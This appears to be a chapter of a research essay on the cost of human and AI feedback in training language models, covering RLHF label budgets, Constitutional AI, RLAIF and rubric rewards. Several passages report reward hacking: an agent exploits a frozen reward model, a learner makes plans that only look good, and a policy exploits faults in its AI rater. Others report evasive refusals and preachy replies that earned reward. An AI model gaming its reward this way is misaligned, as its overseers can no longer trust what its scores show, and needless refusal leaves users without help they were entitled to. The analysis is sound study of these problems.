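Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the approach could work. They estimated that practical training would require cutting human feedback by several orders of magnitude, and they managed with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the simulated-robot tasks, they trained agents with 700 answers from a human rater, which took between 35 minutes and an hour at three to five seconds per answer. The contractors who gave the answers had read only one or two sentences about each task. Across robots and Atari games, the agents learned most of the tasks without seeing the true reward, and sometimes did better than agents that had been given it. The researchers suggest that human feedback might sometimes give the agent more useful guidance along the way than the true reward does.

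These results are good evidence that a few judgments can guide a large amount of reinforcement learning, but the goals were simple. The true rewards in the robot tasks depended on distances, positions and velocities, so the reward model had much less to learn than one that must recognise good legal advice. The raters also kept answering new queries while the agent trained. According to the paper, this improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

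InstructGPT applied the same approach to language, using rankings that amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, so the extra training mattered more to them than a hundredfold increase in size.

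That comparison overstates the effect of the rankings. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, and InstructGPT had learned from written demonstrations as well as from rankings. The 1.6 per cent also covers only machine time, not the contractors' pay. Still, InstructGPT came close to meeting Christiano's standard if only computation is counted.

The cost of human labor is easier to see with Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for it. Lambert first estimated that these had cost around $20 million, but he had confused prompts with conversational turns, and each prompt had four turns. He corrected the estimate in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post on Interconnects, to about $8 million, or a little under $6 per comparison.

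In the same post, Lambert says the whole project cost $20–45 million. By his figures, preference labels were 18 to 40 per cent of the total, which is hard to call small. Both numbers are an outsider's estimates, made before paid human work shifted towards writing very difficult problems.

The number of labels doesn't look fixed either. Little more than a year after the InstructGPT paper appeared, Meta had collected about 40 times as many comparisons as there were prompts in that paper's rankings. But the two companies had different aims and collected their data differently, and Meta may have bought more labels because it could afford them. Showing whether labels are a fixed cost would require knowing how many a developer needs as the number of rollouts grows.

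### How fast the label bill grows

The cost of this kind of training, leaving aside pretraining and demonstrations, is

Cost = h × N + c × M,

where N is the number of labels, h the price of a label, M the number of scored rollouts, and c the price of producing and scoring one. The quantity argument and the reply to it disagree about how N depends on M. A simple way to express the possibilities is

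N = k × M^g,

where k is a constant and the exponent g determines how quickly the need for labels grows. If g is 1, ten times as many rollouts require ten times as many labels. If g is 0, the same labels are enough for any number of rollouts.

If a developer's budget for computation, c × M, stays the same while c falls to a tenth of what it was, the developer can afford ten times as many rollouts, and the number of labels rises by a factor of 10^g. If the price of a label also stays the same, spending on labels rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, when g = 0.5, and doesn't rise at all when g = 0. The table shows what would happen under these assumptions to a label bill of $8 million, Lambert's figure for Llama 2.

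| g | Rollouts 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $13 million | $16 million |
| 0.25 | $14 million | $25 million | $45 million |
| 0.5 | $25 million | $80 million | $250 million |
| 1 | $80 million | $800 million | $8 billion |

So the claim that preference data is a fixed cost is true only if g is close to zero. If g is 0.1, a thousandfold fall in the price of a rollout doubles the bill for preference data, which a developer would hardly notice. If g is 0.5, the same fall raises the bill more than thirtyfold. Since Sutton's argument is about many years of cheaper computation, even a value of g well below 1 eventually makes human labour the main expense for a developer whose compute budget never grows.

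Compute budgets do grow, though, which strengthens the reply. If the price of a rollout falls to a quarter and the developer spends ten times as much on rollouts, the number of rollouts grows 40-fold. With g = 0.5, the label bill grows about 6.3-fold, less than the tenfold rise in spending on rollouts, so labels become a smaller share of the total. For this value of g, their share shrinks whenever spending on rollouts grows by a larger factor than the price of a rollout falls. With g = 1, the label bill would grow 40-fold and labels' share would rise.

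A cost can therefore stay small without being fixed. Christiano's 1 per cent allows for this, because 1 per cent of a growing budget is a growing sum. The weaker claim that labels remain a modest share of spending is much easier to defend than the claim that their cost is fixed, and it is enough for the competitiveness standard, which is about whether aligned systems can keep up with others.

The formula treats k and h as constant, but in practice either can change. The second part of the reply concerns k, which would fall if models learned more from each label. If k falls as fast as additional rollouts raise M^g, the total number of labels stays flat even though g is above zero. The price of a label, h, may rise. A comparison took a few seconds in 2017 because each clip lasted one or two seconds. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write fantasy novels, which the user would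 have to read in full to evaluate. If reading a novel takes ten hours and the reader earns $30 an hour, comparing two novels costs $600, about a hundred times as much as a Llama 2 comparison. The total cost of labels would then rise sharply even if the number of labels never changed.

### Labels from an earlier policy

Amortisation also requires old labels to remain useful after the policy changes. Christiano doubted from the start that they would, and wrote in *Efficient feedback* that people have to keep providing new feedback for training to continue.

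An Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, shows what can happen when human feedback stops. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The labels had been good enough to train the first agent, but the second found weaknesses in the reward model that no new labels corrected.

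Companies also tend to buy preference data repeatedly rather than once. Lambert notes that Meta collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 stages. He says that buying such data works best as a continuing process, and that a team that can't fit a delivery into its training pipeline immediately often ends up with stale data. Millions of dollars' worth of labels probably never contribute to a final model, and an estimate of the label cost per rollout would have to include them.

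People's preferences can also change. Lambert argues in his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how a question is framed. He describes this as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. This probably matters little for judging whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, and more for judging how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions.

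The best recent case that labels are cheap comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of using the same number of labels to train a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. The ordinary method, which the paper calls offline, collects all its labels on answers from the starting model, then trains the reward model, then the policy. The online method updates both models after every 64 labels, so each new batch of labels is collected on answers from the current policy.

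They also chose more carefully which answers to compare. Alongside the reward model, they trained a hundred small networks to estimate how uncertain its scores were. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the system requested a comparison of the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in vegetables expressed a positive or negative sentiment. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no information, so the system picked a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral". Christiano and colleagues had tried a cruder version of this selection in 2017, but it made performance worse on some tasks.

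With both changes, fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as 200,000 did with the offline method. At the price implied by Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, the labels would cost about $110,000 instead of about $1.1 million. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage grows with scale, so that a million labels used their way would match a billion used offline.

The projection deserves caution because it extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 labels used in training. The experiment also used no human raters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback made the choices and determined which policy won at the end. Its judgments don't vary with fatigue or drift over time. The tenfold saving therefore shows how efficiently a policy can learn one stable set of preferences, and it could be smaller with human raters.

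Even taken at face value, the result is much stronger evidence that labels can be cheap than that their cost is fixed. Part of the saving came from asking about the current policy's answers, so raters have to stay available throughout training. For every comparison it requests, the algorithm also generates 16 answers to that prompt and another 16 to a prompt that nobody labels, which makes one label for every 32 rollouts. Labels therefore grow in proportion to rollouts over the course of a run, so g is 1. A developer could generate more answers per label, but the experiment was not designed to measure how many more would be possible before quality suffered.

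Developers may also buy more labels simply because more labels help. Asghari and colleagues fit their results with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where w is how often the trained policy beats the starting one, n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When n equals a, the policy wins half the time. Beyond that, every doubling of the labels reduces the remaining gap to a 100 per cent win rate by the same proportion. The gains get smaller but never stop, so a developer with a larger budget always has some reason to buy more. Earlier work by Hou and colleagues in 2024, which the DeepMind paper cites, found that current RLHF methods gained little from substantially more preference data. That would keep the label bill down, but for a reason that should worry supporters of RLHF. If extra labels no longer improve the model, the developer has saved money on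 a method that has stopped improving.

### Outputs that raters cannot judge

A label is worth buying only if the person who gives it can tell which output is better. The reply assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption but limit it to "many tasks". They name several kinds of work that unaided users would struggle to judge, including machine code, a large corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects might take years to appear. Asghari and colleagues expect this difficulty to spread as AI improves and its responses become more complex.

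Christiano's essay on scalable control gives a more everyday example, in which a user rewards a reinforcement learner by pressing a button and the learner becomes a world-class party planner. Because the user knows less about parties than the learner does, it has to produce plans that look good to her, which may differ from the plans that would lead to the best party. Christiano counts this arrangement among the methods that get worse as AI improves. A reward model trained on her choices would have the same problem.

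Amortisation makes such errors more serious. When people score every answer themselves, one misjudgment produces one wrong reward, but a reward model that learns a mistake shared by several raters can repeat it in millions of rollouts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error in 2017 by assuming that raters answered at random 10 per cent of the time, which covers lapses of attention but not shared mistakes.

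Leike and colleagues propose giving the user assistants. For the fantasy novel, other agents could help the user judge the book by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing how the characters develop. People would first train the assistants on these narrower tasks, using the same kind of feedback. At each later stage, the user would do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on agents trained earlier. This could keep both the number of labels and the time per label manageable, but an assistant's mistakes might lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to train. Leike and colleagues considered it an open question whether those errors would accumulate.

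## The reply that AI feedback removes the human bottleneck

Leike and colleagues proposed models that would help a person judge. A bolder reply to the quantity argument is to have a model make the judgment itself. If a model can label the reward model's training data, the cost of a label becomes the cost of computation, and labels should get cheaper as computation does.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale use of AI feedback. The goal was to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label answers as harmful.

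The researchers began with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In their example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then instructed the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second instruction told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the break-in. The researchers call such a pair of instructions a principle. They wrote 16 principles, drew one at random for each revision, and had the model revise each answer four times. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and some ordinary helpful answers to produce the starting policy.

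The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

Next, the starting policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. To rate them, a separate model received the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them. One principle was to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that this model gave to A and B as its next token became the label, so 0.7 and 0.3 meant a 70 per cent preference for A. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues called this version reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

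People still supplied all 135,296 helpfulness labels, and the AI labels made up 57 per cent of the total. People also wrote the principles, a few worked examples for the models to follow, and about one in seven of the 1.28 million prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. The helpful model at the start of the process had also learned from human feedback.

Crowdworkers then compared the models and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the one trained on AI labels was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But part of the gap reflects a change of instructions that put the human labels at a disadvantage. The workers who gave those labels had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which often meant rewarding evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, workers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question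 and explained any objection.

That change also shows an advantage of the method. When developers change their minds about evasive answers, they can rewrite a few sentences and generate new labels, while human labels collected under the old instructions go out of date. Bai and colleagues reworded their principles when too much training made their policy preachy, and this seemed to help. The policy had started telling people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

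### AI labels and human labels on the same answers

Constitutional AI changed too many things at once to show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the two more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, one of the company's language models, relabel pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate policy, starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

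To label a pair of answers, the large model first generated an explanation of which was better, then assigned a probability to each. Such models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran the process again with the order reversed and averaged the two results.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. Human evaluators compared the trained policies with a baseline that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately.

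| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared the two trained policies side by side, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries than the baseline, so the length correction matters, but it affects them about equally.

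Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure assumes GPT-4's 2023 prices for two runs, each reading about 830 tokens and writing 61. The human figure assumes Google Cloud's rates for reading 304 words and leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. If a model could have given labels of the same quality, the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost $84,000 at six cents each, compared with Lambert's estimate of about $8 million.

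The long-term price trend matters more to the quantity argument than the price in 2023. With AI raters, labels get cheaper as rollouts do, so a developer can afford to rate every rollout. Lee and colleagues also tried this, in a variant called direct RLAIF. A model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model and no old labels that could become outdated. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74 per cent of the time, and the answers in the helpfulness experiment 66 per cent of the time. In the helpfulness experiment, the rater and the starting policy were the same model, so the model had in effect improved by learning from its own ratings.

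This is a strong answer to the claim that ratings cannot keep up with computation, but a much weaker answer to Silver and Sutton's argument about quality. An AI rater that reads a treatment plan is still predicting whether the plan will work, and it learned much of its medicine from what doctors wrote. If doctors underrate a new treatment, the model may well do the same across millions of ratings.

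### Learning from a stronger model's answers

AI feedback can also look more useful than it is when the rater is much more capable than the model being trained. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a recipe that was common among open models. Developers first fine-tuned a model on demonstrations written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. Any improvement in the second stage might have come from switching to a stronger teacher rather than from using ratings.

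The researchers fine-tuned several open base models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts and used the rest for feedback from GPT-4 or Claude. The feedback generally raised the models' win rates by more than ten percentage points, although one small Llama model gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. They then fine-tuned the same base models, without feedback, on GPT-4's or Claude's answers to all the prompts. This matched or beat training with feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

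One likely reason is that ratings can only reinforce answers the policy already produces. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that learned from comparisons of its own answers improved but still did worse than one that copied the teacher, because it had rarely produced an answer good enough to learn from.

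People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, which was a large part of the case for RLHF. AI feedback may not have this advantage, because a model has to process the prompt and both answers before it can compare them, and this may take more computation than writing an answer of its own.

GPT-4 and Claude also did all the evaluating in these experiments, with no human check. Since the same model gave the feedback and judged the results, one would expect the policies trained on its feedback to have an advantage, which makes their failure to win more persuasive. But the finding applies to developers who have a stronger model to copy, and a company training the world's strongest model has none. Lee and colleagues' main comparison may not apply to such a company either, because their rater was much larger than the policies. In another of their experiments, a single model filled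 both roles, and evaluators still preferred its answers to the baseline's about two times in three.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people paid to write demonstrations often write worse answers than the ones they would choose. For the most capable models, AI feedback is therefore useful only to the extent that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. Developers have tried to increase that difference by using more computation for judging.

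### Raters that reason before they score

A standard reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so extra computation at that point doesn't improve the score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that generates principles a good answer to each prompt should meet, then a critique of each answer, then a score from 1 to 10. Sampling makes each run slightly different, so researchers can run the model 32 times on the same answers and add up the scores. Two answers that both get 7 on a single run might total 221 and 209 over 32 runs.

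The researchers trained the judge by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point if it gave the highest score to the answer marked as best in existing preference data, and lost 1 point if it did not. The check is automatic, but the correct answers still come from preference labels.

The 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 67.9 across several tests of reward models with one sampled critique, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using a second model of the same size to select the better half of the 32 critiques raised the average to 72.8. On one of the tests, the judge with 32 critiques did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter version with one.

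The gains from voting shrank quickly, with 2.7 points added by going from one reading to eight and 0.4 by the next 24. A single reading in which the judge always chose the most probable next token scored 69.9, so about two of the 3.1 points gained by voting only offset the randomness that sampling had introduced. Liu and colleagues tested the judge on benchmarks and left its use in training a policy for future work.

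Averaging more samples from a model can make it a worse judge. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled explanations from PaLM 2, its agreement with human labels fell from 78 per cent to between 73 and 76, depending on how much randomness they allowed. PaLM 2 had not been trained specifically as a judge, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did no better with principles it had written itself than with none. It improved on the same comparisons when the researchers kept only the principles that had led it to the correct verdict, but they needed labels to identify those principles.

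*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) tries to do without preference labels. It gives the policy more reward when a second model assigns higher probability to each token of the policy's answer. According to two AI judges, this improved small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in every comparison with their untrained versions. The paper describes one result as matching a model trained on preference data, but the label-free model won only 44 per cent of those comparisons. The second model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so any human input to that training still affected the reward.

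This reward is also an unusually clear example of what Silver and Sutton object to. It measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so a choice with a 1 in 2 chance scores 0.7 and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance scores 9.2. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's famous 37th move at 1 in 10,000, so a judge that had learned only to predict human moves would have penalised the move heavily.

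### Grading one answer with a rubric

Lambert writes that AI feedback began as a substitute for human preference labels, and that the same methods later made it possible to evaluate models at scale and to reward answers by rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI, describes the rubric version in detail.

A model decides whether an answer meets each criterion in the prompt's rubric. The reward is

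r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

The researchers sorted criteria into four categories and weighted them by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a user writes, "My father takes warfarin and has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots. An invented rubric for this prompt might have five criteria, fewer than the 7 to 20 in the study. The last column shows the verdicts on one answer.

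| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says that a sudden, severe headache or one after a fall needs emergency care | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Asks what other medicines he takes | Optional | 0.3 | No |
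| Does not tell him to skip his warfarin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer earns 2.6 of a possible 3.9, a reward of 0.67. Training compares this reward with those of the policy's other answers to the same prompt, and the study used 16 answers per prompt. If the rewards average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, this answer is (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.20, or about 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the algorithm makes it more probable.

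Under the formula, an answer that says only "I can't help with that" still earns 0.9 / 3.9, or 0.23, because it avoids the pitfall. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on AI agents, includes a grading prompt with a third verdict, "not applicable", for criteria about situations that never arose. If the rubric dropped those criteria from both sums, the refusal would earn nothing.

The human time in this example depends mostly on who writes the rubric. The times below are assumptions.

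| Step | Done by | How often | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reference answer | Doctor | Once per prompt | 20 minutes |
| Write and categorise the criteria | Doctor, or a model using the reference answer | Once per prompt | 30 minutes, or none |
| Set a weight for each category | Researcher | Once per project | A few minutes |
| Write 16 answers | Policy | Every pass | None |
| Give 80 verdicts | Grading model | Every pass | None |
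| Calculate rewards and adjust the policy | Training program | Every pass | None |

At 30 seconds per verdict, a doctor would need 40 minutes to make the 80 verdicts involved in grading the 16 answers by hand. Writing the reference answer and the rubric takes 50 minutes, so the rubric saves no human time on a single pass. If training returns to the prompt ten times, grading by hand would take nearly seven hours, while the reference answer and rubric would still take 50 minutes. A rubric saves human time when it is used repeatedly or when a model writes it.

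Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could write the rubrics. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,500 health prompts, using rubrics from different sources, and scored it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
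| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones. Removing the reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points, which the researchers take to show the importance of expert guidance. That conclusion favours a company in the labelling business, but the finding that models can write the rubrics does not. Even the rubrics written without reference answers did much better than asking a judge for a score alone. In a separate experiment, one generic rubric for every prompt did worse than specific ones, which suggests that criteria can't be written once for all tasks.

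The main experiments used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. On the health test, the best rubric method did up to 31 per cent better, in relative terms, than using a judge's score alone. But the same model graded answers both in training and on that test, so the policy may partly have learned what that grader rewards. The improvement on multiple-choice science questions was smaller, at up to 7 per cent, but it is easier to trust because the correct answers are known.

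Later work has tended to combine sources of reward rather than look for a single replacement for people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve a judge that writes its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points to research on combining many cheap but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Simply pooling the two may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones did not improve summaries.

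### The human input that remains

Principles take the least human work. Constitutional AI used 16 for its comparisons, regardless of how many answers the policy wrote. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports useful labels from a 13-billion-parameter model given only one principle, such as "best for humanity". The model first wrote its own answer, then criticised the others by comparing them with it. People still have to revise principles when a policy behaves badly in ways they didn't foresee, as Anthropic's researchers did with the preachy replies. This work grows with the number of problems people notice and new uses for the model, and only indirectly with the number of rollouts.

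The number of rubrics and reference answers needed grows with the number of different prompts. Sixteen more attempts at the warfarin question need no new criteria. But a policy that already meets every criterion has nothing more to learn from that question, so a much longer training run needs new and harder prompts. If experts write a rubric for each prompt, and the number of attempts per prompt stays the same, human work grows in proportion to rollouts, just as it would with ratings. Models can do most of the writing instead, though the quality drops somewhat if they have no reference answers. The opposing argument, that more computation calls for more expertise, relies in large part on how much developers spend on the experts who still do this work.

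Seed labels are the human judgments that researchers use to teach an AI rater what a good answer is, or to check its ratings. Constitutional AI used human comparisons of helpfulness. Lee and colleagues collected no new labels for their AI raters, but they chose the raters' instructions by testing variants on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task. The number of seed labels does not have to rise with the number of rollouts in a training run. It may have to rise when the policy moves to new kinds of work or begins to write answers unlike any in the seed data, because nobody has checked whether the rater is still accurate in those cases.

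Audits, in which people check the trained model, are the hardest to classify. Anthropic collected 18,409 human comparisons to test 24 versions of its models, or about 770 per version. Measuring a win rate to within three percentage points takes roughly 1,100 comparisons however many rollouts the policy has made, so the human work in this kind of audit grows only with the number of versions tested. Looking for rare faults takes much more work. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 100,000, auditors would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen answers. More rollouts also give the policy more opportunities to find and exploit such faults in its AI rater. *Reward Engine* (2026) borrows a partial remedy from software testing. It tests a reward on counterexamples before training, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases, and keeps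 the reward fixed while it is in use. Rerunning old cases takes only computation, but it protects against a new fault only if that fault resembles one already found.

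## The view that more compute calls for more human expertise

Reward models and AI raters let developers scale up computation without hiring many more people. A third reply to the bitter-lesson argument is that developers will want to hire more people anyway, because human input and computation are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. If so, a company with ten times the computing power would have good reason to employ more experts, and would waste much of that power if it didn't.

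### Whose knowledge

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that scaling made language technology more dependent on human knowledge, even as researchers contributed less of their own. Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge researchers build into a system, which leaves a loophole for the knowledge in training data. Language models improved with scale partly because they took in more of what people had written.

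Rogers traces the confusion to Sutton's examples of chess and Go. A Go program can generate as many games as its computation allows, choose where to learn, and get equally good information from every game. Text has to be written by someone first, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it. She thinks text written by a model doesn't solve this problem. In slides for a talk on the essay, she says that such text can teach another model what a summary looks like, but that the facts in the summary must keep coming from people.

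Rogers limits this claim to fields where human knowledge is a large part of what the system has to model, such as language and culture. The claim applies less well to formal mathematics, where AlphaProof generated millions of new proofs and a program checked them.

The human contribution to language models looks small in company accounts partly because most of it was free. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Nobody has to write that text again, however, so the estimate is a better guide to what developers owe past writers than to what the next model will need.

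Sutton accepts part of Rogers's description. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. When Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for such a system, Sutton said that it could in principle, but that in practice people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, and more scalable methods beat them. Patel disagreed in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he described imitation as complementary to reinforcement learning.

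### What an expert's example saves

Patel developed the point in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn. Patel therefore thinks developers need huge numbers of expert examples in every field where they want a model to be competent.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete the task about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for any company to wait for a success. If imitating experts raises the rate to 80 per cent per step, the policy completes the task in 1.2 per cent of attempts and has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries.

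On an easier task, the expert only saves money. A policy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in about 30,000 attempts. At $1 per attempt, that costs $30,000, and an expert's solution is probably cheaper. If attempts become a thousand times cheaper, the cost falls to $30 and the expert is no longer worth hiring. Cheaper computation replaces experts on some tasks but also brings harder tasks within reach. Demand for experts therefore depends on how quickly developers move on to the harder tasks. Developers can also break a long task into short ones or reward partial progress, though someone still has to design the stages.

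Patel says that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He gives no source for that number, but he points to job listings from the data companies Mercor and Surge, including one for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. He says so many experts are needed because models learn very inefficiently. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

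Bigger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size cannot close such a gap. He relies on a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters P and number of training tokens D:

error = E + A / P^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides its computation optimally between size and data, the middle term is 0.28 / 0.34, or 0.82, times as large as the last. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error. That would reduce the tokens needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside a gap of many thousands.

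The calculation applies to current pretraining methods. A better learning algorithm would have different constants or a different formula, and Patel says that AI companies hope to automate research and have the automated researchers find such an algorithm. Until then, a company that wants its model to do a new job probably has to buy a lot of data about that job.

Patel also argues that data must be the main source of progress because open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by collecting a model's answers. This evidence is weaker because ideas also spread through publications and rumours, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

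Will Depue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, calls data "the binding constraint" on automating the economy. He estimates that only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist, and says that much of what models still lack is in private files or people's heads. He also gives a reason why expertise might become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that makes a model 1 per cent better may be worth little when the model can do half of a job, but a great deal if it takes the model from 99 per cent of the job to all of it.

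### The price of a wasted attempt

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, use dollar estimates to argue that compute and human expertise are complements. They expected a policy would soon make 64 attempts at each training task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4, one pass through a task costs 64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480. Five passes cost $2,400, so a developer who buys a poor task for $100 may waste $2,400 of compute on it.

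The $15 is a selling price, so it reflects the developer's cost only if the developer could otherwise have sold the tokens. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, $240 of computation is at risk, and an expensive task is harder to justify. Erdil and colleagues have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks.

They predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. The evidence so far suggests that prices are lower. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000. In a later discussion published by Mechanize, one speaker says that developers want cheaper training environments in very large quantities, and will pay more per case for tests that human researchers read.

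Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model of production,

data spending / compute spending = k × (price of data / price of compute)^(1 − σ),

where k is a constant. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and experts cost the same, data spending rises 3.2-fold relative to compute spending when σ is 0.5. The ratio doesn't change when σ is 1, and it falls to a tenth when σ is 2. Complements in this sense have a σ below 1. In Sutton's examples, a new method eventually let computation do the experts' work, which corresponds to a σ well above 1. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on tasks and spending on computation to grow in proportion, as they would if σ were exactly 1. Even that would mean steadily more human work as compute budgets grow.

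### What developers spend on human data

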